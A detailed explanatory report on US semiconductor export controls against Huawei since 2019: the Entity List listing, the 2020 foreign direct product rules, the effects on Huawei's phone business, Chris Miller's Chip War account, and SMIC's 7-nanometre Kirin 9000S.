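# Huawei and US semiconductor export controls since 2019

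## How US export law reaches Huawei: the 2019 listing and the 2020 rules

Huawei Technologies is a Chinese company, based in Shenzhen, that makes mobile network equipment and smartphones and has lately become an important Chinese alternative to Nvidia in chips for artificial intelligence. It has more than 200,000 employees (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). Since May 2019 the United States has used export law to keep advanced chips away from it. In 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign parties to whom nobody may send controlled items without a licence. In 2020 BIS widened the class of controlled items to include chips that foreign companies make abroad with American technology.

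Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, designs the Kirin processors for Huawei's phones and the Ascend processors for AI computing. Like most chip designers, it has no factory and sends its designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. Until 2020, TSMC in Taiwan made HiSilicon's most advanced chips. HiSilicon's engineers laid out and checked their circuits with American electronic design automation software, and TSMC's production lines included American machines, but the finished chips contained little that an American company had made. Export law in 2019 dealt mostly with where a product came from and what was inside it, so it was hard to apply to these chips. BIS spent the next fifteen months working around that limit.

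### The May 2019 listing

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in 26 destinations to the Entity List on 16 May 2019. Its rule, *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), lists three HiSilicon companies among the affiliates, in Shenzhen, Wuhan and Suzhou. BIS gave no advance notice and took no public comment, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such rules from both requirements.

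For every listed company, the notice requires a licence for all items "subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), a phrase that defines which goods fall under American jurisdiction. An item is subject to the EAR if it is of American origin, wherever it is now. A foreign-made item is also subject to the EAR if it contains more than a set share of controlled American content or is the "direct product" of certain American technology. The licence requirement covers exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries, and transfers within a single country. Licence exceptions, which let many ordinary shipments go without an application, do not apply. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless the applicant persuades it otherwise.

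The seller must get the licence, and Huawei breaks no export rule by placing an order. A seller who ships without a licence risks heavy fines and, in some cases, the loss of its own export privileges, as White & Case warned clients in *BIS Issues Rules on the Scope of Entity List Restrictions* (2020). For a foundry that needs a steady supply of American machines and spare parts, losing access to them would be worse than a heavy fine.

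BIS softened the listing almost at once. Four days later it issued a temporary general licence, a blanket permission that anyone could use without applying, for 90 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary General License* (2019) allowed four kinds of dealing with Huawei:

- maintenance of networks already in operation, under contracts signed by 16 May 2019
- support and software updates for handset models already on sale by that date
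- disclosure of security vulnerabilities
- work on 5G technical standards in recognised standards bodies

In *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019), then Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said the licence gave operators "time to make other arrangements". He had in mind existing phone users and rural broadband networks. One trade association later told BIS that as many as a quarter of rural American carriers ran Huawei equipment. The licence did not cover new phones or chips. BIS repeatedly extended it until 13 August 2020, then let everything lapse except the permission to share security vulnerabilities. A separate rule had already dealt with standards work in June 2020.

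On 19 August 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the list, 19 under Huawei's existing entry and 27 under new ones, according to its records. That brought the total to 115 entities, including Huawei itself. On 17 August 2020 BIS added another 38, mostly cloud-computing units and customer laboratories, bringing the total to 153. It gave much the same reason both times, saying that without a licence requirement on the affiliates, Huawei would probably use them to get round the restriction on the parent.

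### The indictment, and why the listing did not need a conviction

BIS based the 2019 listing largely on a criminal case. Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn had charged Huawei on 13 counts, including knowingly causing the supply of goods, technology and banking services from the United States to Iran without the Treasury licence that sanctions law requires. BIS cited the indictment "to illustrate" its finding and did not need a conviction to list the company.

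A committee of officials decides who goes on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a party has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, and a significant risk of future conduct is enough to meet it. BIS listed the 68 affiliates on risk alone. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

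Prosecutors later expanded the indictment, and the case went to trial in September 2026. On 24 November, after more than two months, the jury found Huawei and three affiliates guilty on 10 of 12 counts (Frank, 2026, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*). The convictions cover bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The jury acquitted Huawei of conspiracy to obstruct justice and of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, in which prosecutors had portrayed the company as a criminal enterprise. Huawei's lawyer, Brian Heberlig, said the company would appeal. Sisak and Neumeister reported that sentencing was expected in September 2027, with penalties that could run to billions of dollars.

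The verdict did not change Huawei's place on the Entity List. The convictions support what BIS believed about Iran in 2019, but the licence requirement had by then been in force for seven and a half years without them. The acquittals do not weaken the listing either. When the Commerce Department restated its reasons in May 2020, it named obstruction of justice as one of the allegations it had relied on, and the jury has now rejected the conspiracy charge on that point. But the listing required only reasonable cause, not proof of guilt. A fine does not restrict chip sales to Huawei either. *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial* (Ganglani, 2026) quotes Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, on how the company had grown despite years of sanctions.

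### What the listing left open

The Entity List requires a licence only for items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). In 2019, Kirin processors made by TSMC in Taiwan were not subject to the EAR.

The chip was not of American origin, and its American content fell below the threshold, which for most goods bound for China is 25 per cent of the value. That calculation counts only what is physically or digitally inside the product. It excludes the machine that etched the chip and the software used to lay out the circuit, however indispensable they may have been.

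The foreign direct product rule brings some foreign-made goods under US export law because American technology, software or equipment was used to make them. The rule was decades old, and before May 2020 it was narrow. Whether it applied depended on the American technology, the foreign product and the destination country, and it generally applied only where the government controlled both the technology and the product for national security reasons. It did not cover ordinary phone processors. *Commerce Ramps Up Huawei Export Restrictions*, a law-firm alert from the time, called the goods it did cover a relatively small subset.

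So TSMC could go on making HiSilicon's chips. American companies needed a licence to send HiSilicon new design software, but the listing did not cover its use of programs it already had, or the chips it designed with them. The Commerce Department wrote in *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* (2020) that Huawei was designing semiconductors with American software and "commissioning their production in overseas foundries using U.S. equipment". This account comes from the agency that wanted a stronger rule, but the new rule's grace period supports it, because BIS wrote that period for foundries that had already started production on Huawei orders.

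BIS could have lowered the content threshold for Huawei instead. Covington's *Commerce Department Amends Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule, Further Restricting Transfers to Huawei* (2020), a law firm's note, mentions that officials had considered this and apparently dropped it as unlikely to have much effect. A lower threshold catches few chips if they contain almost no American content, even though the factories that make them use American technology.

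### May 2020: chips that Huawei designed

On 15 May 2020 BIS added a footnote to the Entity List, footnote 1, and attached it to Huawei and its 114 listed affiliates and to no one else. The footnote created a special version of the foreign direct product rule for them. For a finished chip, as the text in the Federal Register (2020) sets out, four things had to be true before the seller needed a licence:

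1. A plant outside the United States, or a "major component" of one, produced the chip. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.
2. That plant or equipment was itself the direct product of American technology or software in one of sixteen listed categories.
3. The chip was the direct product of Huawei's own technology or software, which in practice meant that HiSilicon had designed it.
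4. The seller knew that the chip was destined for Huawei or a listed affiliate.

The rule thus covers two steps, in which American know-how goes into a machine and the machine makes a chip. Under the usual definition, a "direct product" is only the immediate result of using a technology, so the chip would not count as the direct product of the know-how behind the machine. The rule covers the chip by treating the machine as the direct product and then controlling what the machine makes. It applies even if the chip contains nothing American and a Taiwanese company owns the machine. The sixteen categories also include technology that the United States otherwise controls only for anti-terrorism reasons, a much less sensitive grade than national security. Including this technology brought ordinary chipmaking equipment within the rule.

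A second branch of the footnote covered design software. If Huawei or HiSilicon developed an item with listed American software, the item was subject to the EAR regardless of which machines were used later. BIS gave the example of a circuit design made with electronic design automation software. Covington noted that this might cover even a foundry with no American tools, if it made chips from a HiSilicon design produced with American software and sent them back to Huawei. The firm found the branch's wording significantly ambiguous and based its reading partly on officials' statements about it.

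Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, not just certainty. BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts, so a foundry could not protect itself by not asking where a HiSilicon chip was going. The knowledge test applies only to the destination, so a seller who knew the chips were for Huawei needed a licence even if it did not know that its machines were derived from American technology.

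The rules gave foundries time to finish chips already in production. Foundries could ship chips to Huawei without a licence if production had started before 15 May 2020 and the chips left before midnight on 14 September 2020, about 120 days later.

The rule was weak because it applied only to Huawei's own designs. Huawei could no longer freely have its own chips made, but a non-American company could design a phone processor, have it made at TSMC on the same American machines, and sell it to Huawei without a licence. Covington noticed that a manufacturer could also avoid the rule by building a Huawei-branded product to a Huawei design and shipping it straight to Huawei's customers, since the goods would never be destined for Huawei. Companies also complained to BIS that many parties contribute to the design of a modern chip, and that nobody could say how much input from Huawei made a design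 Huawei's.

### August 2020: chips from anyone

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed these openings on 17 August 2020. Its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) removed the Huawei-design condition from both branches of the footnote. The factory branch now applied to a chip "no matter from whose design", and to finished or unfinished wafers (the silicon discs on which foundries make chips). This also resolved the complaint about joint designs, but not as the companies had hoped, because the rule now applied regardless of who designed the chip.

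The link to Huawei moved from the origin of the design to the transaction. A seller now needed a licence if it knew either of two things:

- that the item would go into, or help to make or develop, any part, component or equipment that Huawei produced, bought or ordered
- that Huawei was a party to the transaction in any role, for instance as purchaser, as intermediate or final consignee (a party that receives the goods), or as end user

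Orrick's *U.S. Expands Export Restrictions Against Huawei* (2020) described the aim of the August 2020 rule as stopping Huawei from buying foreign chips to replace those it could no longer make. The State Department, in a statement that White & Case quoted, referred to "off-the-shelf" chips produced with American tools. BIS also wanted the rule to be fairer to American chip companies, which had been losing sales to foreign rivals with no gain in security. Since May 2019 an American company had needed a licence to sell Huawei an American-made chip, while a foreign rival with a similar product often had not. The Commerce Department (2020) said the new rule would restrict foreign-made chips to the same degree as comparable American ones.

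BIS turned down most requests to narrow the rule. One association asked it to exempt older, less dense chips, such as those used in radio parts, arguing that they matter much less for security. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction. It also said that any listed equipment used at any stage, from product engineering to final testing, counts as "essential" to production. A single inspection machine based on American technology is therefore enough to meet that test. Covington's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology Abroad* (2020) concluded that the rule would cover a very broad range of foreign-made semiconductors because American technology is so common in chip design and manufacture.

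### Two chips under three versions of the law

Comparing two chips shows the effect most clearly. One is a Kirin processor that HiSilicon designs with American software. The other is a standard phone processor that a designer outside the United States, with no tie to Huawei, sells to several phone makers. TSMC makes both in Taiwan on lines with American machines. Neither chip has much American content, and both sellers know that the chips will end up in Huawei phones.

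| Date of shipment | Kirin chip | Off-the-shelf chip |
|---|---|---|
| From 16 May 2019 | No licence | No licence |
| From 15 May 2020 | Licence, unless production began before 15 May | No licence |
| From 17 August 2020 | Licence, unless production began before 15 May | Licence, unless production began before 17 August |
| From 15 September 2020 | Licence | Licence |

In 2019 Huawei was on the Entity List, but neither chip was subject to the EAR, so TSMC could still ship the Kirin and the other designer could still sell its processor.

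The May 2020 rule covered the Kirin because it met all four conditions: a foreign plant made it, the plant's machines were derived from American technology, HiSilicon designed it, and it was destined for Huawei. The other processor met every condition except the one about design, so the rule did not cover it, even though it might have been made on the same production line in the same week.

That difference disappeared in August. The designer of the off-the-shelf processor now needed a licence because it knew that its chip would go into a phone Huawei produced. It needed one even if it sold the chip to a contract manufacturer that assembled phones to Huawei's order. Shipping the finished phones directly to Huawei's customers no longer avoided the requirement, because Huawei had still ordered them. Only sellers with no knowledge of Huawei's part in the deal were exempt, and the broad definition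 of knowledge meant that few sellers qualified.

BIS also gave the newly covered chips a grace period, but it kept the old deadline. One company asked for an extension to 15 November to match a realistic production cycle, and BIS refused. A designer with off-the-shelf chips already in production on 17 August therefore had four weeks to finish and ship them, whereas TSMC had had four months for the Kirin.

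The rule applies according to the equipment used to make a chip, regardless of the foundry's nationality. Because it also covers transfers within a country, a Chinese foundry using American-derived equipment needs a licence to supply a chip to Huawei in Shenzhen, just as TSMC needs one to send a chip from Taiwan. This issue came up again when the Chinese foundry SMIC began making Huawei's phone chips.

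BIS can still approve sales that require a licence. The presumption of denial applied to both chips, but in August 2020 BIS added a note that it would review applications case by case for items that could support telecom equipment and devices only below the 5G level, such as 4G phones. A current Kirin, built for 5G phones, did not qualify for case-by-case review. BIS later licensed some sales to Huawei.

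## What losing TSMC did to Huawei, and how Chip War tells it

A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers make, buyers cannot quickly replace, and a government can block. The historian Chris Miller relies on this idea in *Chip War* (2022), a history of the semiconductor industry whose later chapters cover the American campaign against Huawei. Huawei's chokepoint was TSMC's manufacturing.

### When TSMC became a chokepoint

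Miller writes that by the end of the 2010s, only TSMC and Samsung could manufacture the most advanced processors. In a review of *Chip War*, the economist Kenneth Flamm (2024) reports that about three dozen companies made leading-edge chips in 2001, when a plant cost $2 billion, and that three do today, when a production line costs around $15 billion. Huawei could not turn to Samsung instead, because Samsung's plants also used American tools.

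Huawei had no quick substitute for the chips TSMC made. According to an interview in Fortune (2020), SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, was two or three generations behind the industry's leaders. The United States had also acted to keep SMIC from getting advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Huawei could also turn to standard phone chips from Samsung or the Taiwanese designer MediaTek, but unnamed sources told TechCentral in 2020 that it could not get enough of them. From August 2020, those chips needed a licence too.

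The third condition took longest to meet. Washington does not govern TSMC, and Edward Fishman, a former State Department official, writes in an extract from *Chokepoints* (2025) in The Wire China that the 2019 listing "hardly made a dent" in Huawei's business. But Washington could block TSMC's supply of tools. Miller names three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, whose machines every advanced chipmaker needs. The May 2020 rule made TSMC choose between selling to Huawei and buying American technology.

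Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple and brought in more than 15 per cent of its revenue. Fishman writes that the move was risky for Washington because industrial giants like TSMC and Samsung were less used to obeying American sanctions than banks were and had more political weight at home. TSMC nevertheless gave up Huawei's business. TSMC's manufacturing had met the first two conditions for some time, but it met the third only from May 2020.

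CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, drew the opposite lesson from semiconductors, arguing that countries cannot easily turn supply chains into weapons. It was discussing the much broader 2022 controls on China. Huawei was an easier target because it was a single named buyer that depended on one foundry for its best chips.

### Revenue, phones and the stockpile

Huawei's revenue rose from about 859 billion yuan in 2019 to a record 891 billion in 2020. In 2021 it fell by 29 per cent, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. It had recovered to 862 billion yuan by 2024. Huawei (2026) reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan for 2025, with a net profit of 68 billion.

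Huawei is roughly as large as it was before the cut-off, but it sells different things. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025* reports that the company's car technology business grew by 72 per cent in 2025 to 45 billion yuan, after more than quintupling the year before. Without those sales, 2025 revenue would have been about 6 per cent below the 2020 record, before adjusting for inflation.

Huawei's phone business took most of the damage. In the second quarter of 2020 Huawei passed Samsung to become the world's largest smartphone seller, as PhoneArena's *MediaTek sold nearly as many smartphone chips as Qualcomm in Q2* noted. HiSilicon's share of phone processors worldwide peaked at 16 per cent in the same quarter, according to Counterpoint data cited by Asia Times. The pandemic inflated both results. Counterpoint Research (2020) found that the processor market had shrunk by 26 per cent while Huawei's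 shipments in China rose. But HiSilicon's share fell to 3 per cent a year later and to 1 per cent or less in the second quarter of 2022. By the third quarter it was zero, according to Communications Today.

The decline took two years because Huawei had stocked up. When it was listed in May 2019, the research firms Haitong and Canalys indicated that it had been stockpiling critical American components for almost a year. TSMC then used the 2020 grace period to finish Kirin chips already in production. Huawei drew on its stock until 2022. In December of that year, Counterpoint concluded that the HiSilicon chips had run out, according to Asia Times. Huawei's record revenue in 2020 is therefore weak evidence of how strong the rule was, since the rule cut off new supply only in the last months of that year.

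In November 2020 Huawei also sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a consortium of dealers and a company backed by the Shenzhen government. As an independent company, Honor was not on the Entity List and could buy chips again. Huawei's 2021 accounts therefore overstate the damage to its former business, since Honor went on selling phones under its new owners. But Huawei had little reason to sell the brand except the chip shortage, so the lost revenue is still an effect of the rules.

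### Google, network bans and chips

The 2019 listing cut Huawei off from Google's services because Google's apps are American software. This contributed to Huawei's weak phone sales abroad, where buyers expect those apps, but made little difference in China, where the government had already blocked Google. In mid-2020, more than a year after the listing, Huawei could still lead the world in phone sales on the strength of its home market. The loss of Google's apps therefore cannot explain why HiSilicon's share fell to zero.

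Washington was also pressing other governments to keep Huawei out of their mobile networks. The direct effect on Huawei's total sales seems to have been smaller. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025), a think-tank report that opposes the controls, puts Huawei's share of the global telecom equipment market at 29 per cent in early 2018 and 31 per cent by 2024. A source in Fortune (2020) had warned that without TSMC, which also made chips for its base stations, Huawei would "lose the 5G market very fast", but it did not.

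Phones probably accounted for most of the fall in Huawei's revenue in 2021. Total revenue fell by about $40 billion, and Eric Xu, one of the company's rotating chairmen, expected phone revenue alone to fall by at least $30–40 billion that year, according to a headline in Deccan Herald.

The chip rules led to some of the network bans. Light Reading's *Huawei has a chip problem, but it's far from being a write-off* describes the cut-off as part of the campaign against Huawei's network business, meant to stop the company from making equipment that operators would trust. The clearest case is Britain, where Boris Johnson, then prime minister, refused a personal appeal from Donald Trump in January 2020 to exclude Huawei. Within days of the May rule, Fishman writes, Johnson's government opened an emergency review, since nobody knew how well Huawei's equipment would work without high-end chips or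 whether the company could maintain it. Johnson barred Huawei from 5G in July and gave operators until 2027 to remove the Huawei equipment they had. China's new security law for Hong Kong, passed two weeks earlier, also influenced his decision.

### What "presumption of denial" meant in practice

Despite the presumption of denial, BIS approved many licences. By November 2019 it had received about 290 requests and had begun granting some and denying others (Leonard and King 2019, *Some Huawei U.S. Suppliers Get Commerce Okay to Resume Business, Others Denied*). Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021 it approved 113 of the 169 applications it received for Huawei (Foley Hoag, *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*). The approved licences were worth $61 billion.

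A licence permits sales up to a set value, so these figures don't show how much companies actually shipped. The law firm Foley Hoag also pointed out that companies had presumably applied for items they were confident about. Barnes Richardson's *BIS Has Approved $100 Billion Worth of Huawei and SMIC Export Licenses* (2021) notes that BIS itself called the period "an arbitrary snapshot in time". Even with these licences, ITIF estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024.

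The approvals mattered most for phones and laptops. In November 2020 Qualcomm, the American phone chip company, told Reuters that it had a licence for several products, including some for 4G, according to NDTV. Huawei had previously bought Qualcomm chips mainly for its cheaper models and used its own Kirin chips in its flagships. Now Qualcomm could sell it phone chips, but TSMC could not make the Kirin. Intel and AMD also had licences, according to Yicai Global's *Qualcomm Gets US Permit to Sell 4G Chips to Huawei, Source Says*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times said in *Qualcomm gets license to provide old-fashioned 4G chips to Huawei* that the Intel and AMD licences mainly helped Huawei's laptop business and did nothing for its 5G phones.

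For chips, BIS roughly followed the 5G threshold in its August 2020 note, which officials could change without rewriting the Entity List. In January 2023 Reuters reported that officials had stopped granting licences for Huawei. A month later the head of BIS told Congress that the policy was still "under assessment". Michael McCaul (2023), chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to ask what the policy was and complained that BIS "appears to deny few if any licenses to Huawei".

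BIS tightened licensing further after Huawei released a new phone in August 2023. On 7 May 2024 it revoked licences held by Intel and Qualcomm, as both companies confirmed in securities filings (Clarke, *Intel, Qualcomm confirm immediate US ban on chip sales to Huawei*). In all, it revoked eight Huawei licences in the first half of that year. A Commerce Department document described by Reuters in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2024) lists the kinds of goods that had been approved, including exercise equipment, office furniture and touchscreen sensors for tablets.

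### Miller's account of Huawei

In *Chip War*, Miller tells how Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, started by buying cheap telecom equipment in Hong Kong and reselling it in China for more. He credits the company's later success more to heavy spending on research and lessons from Western companies than to theft or state support, though he describes that support as generous and notes that Huawei acknowledged in 2003 copying 2 per cent of the code in one of its routers from Cisco, an American competitor. The Publishers Weekly review of the book highlights advice from IBM consultants and technology transfers from American companies.

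Huawei still invests heavily in research. It says it spent 192.3 billion yuan in 2025, or 21.8 per cent of revenue.

Washington first worried about spying through Huawei's equipment. Miller argues that it also developed a broader worry, that a Chinese company had become a leader in mobile networks and chip design. Fishman covers the security case more fully, reporting that shortly before the May 2020 decision, the FBI told the White House that Huawei equipment near American bases could intercept and even disrupt communications about nuclear weapons. Attorney General William Barr added the economic argument that Chinese control of 5G would give Beijing more leverage than American sanctions had ever given Washington.

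Miller explains the 2020 rules through an earlier case. In 2018 the United States banned the export of chipmaking tools to Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip company, and its production stopped within months. The 2020 rules let TSMC keep its American tools but stopped it from using them to make chips for Huawei.

Many in Washington expected China to retaliate, and Miller tries to explain why it did not. He infers that Beijing preferred to live with a much weaker Huawei. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

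1. The United States can deny Huawei advanced chips, because every foundry able to make them needs American tools.
2. China cannot replace those foundries or tools for years.
3. If China struck back at American companies, the United States could cut off more Chinese companies, and China would lose more from that exchange.
4. China did not strike back in any serious way.
5. So Beijing had decided that a diminished Huawei would cost it less than a wider fight.

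The last step is weak because it infers a motive from China's inaction. *China's response to the US tech war*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, cites the analyst Dan Wang for a different reading, "strategic forbearance", in which China could have retaliated by restricting rare earth minerals or access to its market but chose not to. Beijing could also have accepted the damage for a few years while paying for replacements, which would look much the same from outside. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Miller's next chapter describes how the sanctions pushed China to work harder for independence in chips.

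The fourth premise was true when Miller wrote, but it stopped being true in 2023, when China opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American memory chip company. CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* treats the review as retaliation, though for the later controls on China as a whole rather than those on Huawei. Fuller's *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* (2021) supported the second premise, judging China very weak in chipmaking equipment and design software. The real test of that premise came with the phone Huawei released in August 2023.

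### Objections, and Miller since

Flamm's sharpest criticism is that Miller is inconsistent about export controls, so that the reader "is left wondering what changed". Miller thinks Western controls did less to hold back Soviet chipmaking than others believe, yet he calls similar controls a potentially "devastatingly powerful weapon" against China.

Part of an answer is that the number of leading-edge producers has shrunk, as Flamm's own figures show. He faults Miller for ignoring this trend. The Soviet Union tried to copy Western chips in its own factories, whereas Huawei bought finished chips from a foreign foundry, so it had no production of its own to fall back on when the foundry stopped. This helps explain the early damage to Huawei, but it does not show that the damage would last. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, the Cold War body through which Western allies restricted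 exports to communist countries. It finds that the Soviet Union still got key technologies and that today's controls are "similarly porous".

According to TBPN Digest (2025), Miller said in July 2025 that SMIC was five to six years behind TSMC, which supports his earlier premise that China could not soon replace its foreign suppliers. He also said that millions of TSMC's chips had reached Huawei through shell companies. TSMC had stopped selling directly to Huawei in 2020, but the rule works only if the foundry knows who its customer is.

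## The Kirin 9000S and what a 7-nanometre chip proved

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro in late August 2023, while US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China. The phone's published specifications advertised satellite calls but gave no details of the processor, according to Reuters' *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough* (2023). Lim's *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone* (2023) described the timing as a coincidence. Republican congressman Darrell Issa told Raimondo at a hearing on 19 September that it "wasn't an accident", according to the U.S. House of Representatives transcript.

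The Canadian firm TechInsights took the phone apart within days and reported that SMIC had made the processor, the Kirin 9000S, on a 7-nanometre process called N+2. It attributed the chip to SMIC because of "various identifying features" on the die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuit, but did not list them. It worked out the process from measurements. The circuit was finer than SMIC's 14-nanometre process could produce and coarser than the 5-nanometre chips TechInsights had examined. The spacing of the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring matched the 7-nanometre class.

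The Kirin 9000S's 7-nanometre process was a generation behind the 5-nanometre process TSMC had used to make Huawei's Kirin 9000 in 2020. SMIC had also made 7-nanometre chips before. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that SMIC was shipping chips made on N+1, an earlier version of the process (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*). But the Mate 60 Pro was the first consumer product with an N+2 chip, according to Yole Group's *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s SoC in HUAWEI Mate 60 Pro*.

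### What "7-nanometre" means

A process node such as "7-nanometre" is a generation of chipmaking. The number once referred to a length on the chip but is now a label that each foundry chooses for itself. Engineers compare processes by measuring pitch, the distance from one line to the next of the same kind. Ahmad and Wagner give the pitches of SMIC's later N+3 process and the percentage by which each shrank from N+2. Those figures imply that N+2's transistor gates are about 63 nanometres apart and its finest wires about 40.

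Pitches and cell sizes determine density, the number of transistors that fit in a square millimetre. Ahmad and Wagner calculate it from two standard circuit blocks, weighting a simple logic gate at 60 per cent and a larger block that stores one bit at 40 per cent. They get 113.4 million for N+3. Working back from their measurements gives roughly 93 million for N+2, assuming SMIC laid out its cells in much the same way.

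### How SMIC did it without EUV

Foundries print circuits with light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. But SMIC had bought DUV machines from abroad.

A single DUV exposure can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, which is twice the spacing of N+2's finest wires. Multipatterning closes the gap. In the version that Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC uses, the foundry:

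1. prints temporary lines 80 nanometres apart
2. deposits a thin film on both sides of each line
3. removes the lines and leaves the film standing

Each printed line leaves two strips of film, so the pattern now has a pitch of 40 nanometres. Repeating the process halves the pitch again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that on N+3, SMIC starts with a pitch of 128 nanometres and halves it twice to form the transistors' silicon fins, 32 nanometres apart.

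Multipatterning requires SMIC to use extra masks, extra etching and more machine time per wafer. SMIC must also align each pattern with the ones below it to within a few nanometres, and every added step is another chance to spoil the chip. So multipatterning tends to lower the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

To illustrate the effect on cost with invented costs and yields, suppose a foundry spends $10,000 on a wafer with room for 600 chips, roughly the number that would fit if each were the size of the Kirin 9000S.

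| Yield | Working chips | Cost per working chip |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 480 | $21 |
| 50% | 300 | $33 |
| 20% | 120 | $83 |

If multipatterning raises the cost of a wafer by a quarter and the yield is 50 per cent, each chip costs $42, twice as much as one made without multipatterning at 80 per cent yield.

Epoch AI, a research group, points out that yield also drops exponentially as dies get larger if defects fall evenly across a wafer. With half a defect per square centimetre (again an invented figure), about 59 per cent of dies the size of the Kirin 9000S would work, but only 14 per cent of dies of 400 square millimetres, roughly the size of those in Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chip. A process that is good enough for phone chips can therefore be uneconomic for AI chips.

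### Four different claims

Issa told Raimondo that the phone proved China had "achieved seven nanometer capability". That phrase could mean that China was able to make such a chip, make it in volume, make it at a profit, or make it without foreign tools. The teardown showed only that China could make one, since the chip was in a phone that anyone could buy.

A single phone doesn't show how many chips SMIC can make. Raimondo told the same hearing that "we don't have any evidence that they can manufacture seven nanometer at scale", but the phone had been on sale for only about three weeks, so the lack of evidence meant little. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, called SMIC's process "low-yield", according to AJOT's *SMIC ‘Potentially’ Broke Law If It Made Huawei Chip, US Says*. That description is hard to use without a number, because yields of 50 and 20 per cent are both low, yet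 in the illustration above each chip costs two and a half times as much at 20 per cent as at 50.

By November 2024 the House committee chairman Michael McCaul was citing industry experts who thought SMIC might soon make more than a million AI chips for Huawei (McCaul (2024), in *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*). That estimate probably overstates SMIC's output, because many of the dies in one of the two chip models he named reportedly came from TSMC, as Epoch AI notes. Phone shipments are better evidence of volume. SMIC went on to make the Kirin 9010 and 9020 on N+2, and Huawei's phone shipments in China rose by 13 per cent in the first eight months of 2026 while the market shrank by 7 per cent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). SMIC can evidently make enough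 chips for a large phone business, though not as many as Huawei wants.

SMIC's profit on the chip is harder to judge. Yole Group sells a teardown-based estimate of what the Kirin 9000S cost to make. An analyst can count the layers in a chip and price the steps, but a teardown doesn't show the yield or what Huawei paid SMIC. Huawei had no other foundry for a 5G phone chip and may have been willing to pay far more than a normal customer. State money also makes it possible for SMIC to keep producing at a loss. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that even N+3, SMIC's later and better process, does not match TSMC's comparable one on cost.

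A teardown cannot show whose tools made a chip, because it reveals the shape of the lines but not the machine that printed them. Ahmad and Wagner could tell double from quadruple patterning on N+3, but they would not say from their images which layers of TSMC's chip had used EUV. Other evidence points to foreign tools. In 2022 SMIC was still receiving American ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into silicon to set its electrical properties. In September 2026 Huawei claimed that its newest phone chip had no US-made components (Amir, 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made*). The claim is about what is in the chip, and it would be true of many chips that TSMC makes on American machines.

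Miller's premise in *Chip War* that China could not replace foreign foundries or tools for years was only partly right. Huawei found a Chinese foundry within three years, but for a less advanced chip, and that foundry still depended on foreign tools.

### Did SMIC break the rule?

The August 2020 rule applied to SMIC as well as TSMC, so SMIC needed a licence to supply the Kirin 9000S if it used listed American-derived equipment at any essential stage. SMIC could hardly claim not to know its customer, since HiSilicon had designed the chip.

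American rules on chipmaking tools had been loose. BIS put SMIC and six of its subsidiaries on the Entity List in December 2020 (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials*, 2026), but it applied its strictest policy only to tools "uniquely capable" of making chips at 10 nanometres and below. Multipatterning makes that test nearly useless, because a foundry can make 7-nanometre chips on machines meant for older ones by patterning a layer in several passes. McCaul warned about the wording that same month. According to his 2024 letter, BIS later approved $40 billion of exports to SMIC over six months and denied fewer than 1 per cent of applications.

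In October 2022 BIS began to control tools according to what the receiving plant made, and required licences to supply them to plants in China producing advanced logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres and below. The Dutch government began requiring export licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines on 1 September 2023, days after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale. Neither measure required SMIC to give up machines it had already installed. McCaul also complained that BIS applied a presumption of denial only to SMIC's most advanced line, SMIC South, even though a wafer bridge connected it to a plant that could still get the same tools.

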